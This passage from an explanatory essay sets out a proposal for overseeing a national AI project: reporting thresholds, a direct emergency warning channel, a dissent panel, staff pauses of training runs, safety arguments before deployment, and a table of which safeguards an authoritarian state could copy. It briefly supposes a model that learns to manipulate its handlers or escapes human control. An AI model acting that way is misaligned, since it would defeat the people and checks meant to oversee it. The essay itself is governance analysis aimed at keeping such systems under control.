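Staff would have to report on a model at regular intervals, whenever its effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever it showed a dangerous ability on a predefined list. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the reporting thresholds well below the level at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to prepare.

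For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The version in use in 1979 delivered a message to all its recipients at once.

Such a channel would help when officials filter out bad news. In the earlier example, where a warning had to pass through four people, leaders learned of 41% of cases, but only if the engineer always raised the alarm. If only 30% of engineers dared to, leaders would learn of about 12% of cases through the old chain and 30% through a direct channel. The direct channel would more than double the warnings that reach leaders, but most engineers would still keep quiet.

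Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds a way for staff to dissent, based on one at the American nuclear regulator. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the staff member's chain of command, would examine each complaint, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to remain anonymous. She prefers this to a system that only collects complaints, because the panel would have to try to settle the disagreement.

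Even junior staff could pause a training run for up to an hour if they suspected an immediate and extreme danger. They would alert one designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Pauses could slow the project, and a saboteur could use them to interrupt it, but the one-hour limit would reduce the damage.

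A formal right to pause might not be enough. The managers at Mayak in 1949 could have stopped production, but they were afraid to. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would make stopping an ordinary duty. The technical team would have to argue convincingly that continuing was safe before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use and before giving a model more access. The board could let the team proceed only by a supermajority.

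She thinks that nobody may be able to make such an argument for very advanced models in time, so pauses would probably be necessary. A single national project could pause more easily than competing companies can, because no domestic rival could overtake it. But it would still have foreign rivals, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests were inconclusive, fear of being overtaken by an adversary might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

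### What an authoritarian state could copy

An authoritarian government could adopt some of these features without giving up any power, but others work only if someone can overrule the government or expose its mistakes.

| Feature | What it depends on | Could an authoritarian state copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emergency warnings | Leaders who want bad news and staff who dare to send it | Yes, though fear would reduce its value |
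| Separate risk team | Expertise and access to the models | Yes |
| Right of junior staff to stop training | Protection from later punishment | The rule is easy to copy, but the protection is not |
| Binding safety board | Leaders who obey its decisions | Only for as long as they choose to |
| Audits reported to a legislature and partly published | An independent legislature and press | Unlikely |
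| Company veto | Secure property and independent courts | Unlikely |

The board would be the hardest part of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for China to copy. She wants Congress to give it legal authority, so the project's leaders could not simply ignore it. A Chinese leader could appoint equally good experts and order everyone to obey them, but could also dismiss them when they rejected a model he wanted. An American board would be more secure, but Congress could still create exemptions like those for the weapons plants, or leave posts unfilled.

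Authoritarian leaders have good reason to copy the internal warnings, because a model that escapes human control could threaten them too. They have much less reason to publish audits or let outsiders sue, since these mainly help people the project might harm without harming the regime. If a state laboratory built a model that was safe for its owners but could help attack a foreign power grid, the leaders might learn of this through the direct warning channel and consider it a success.
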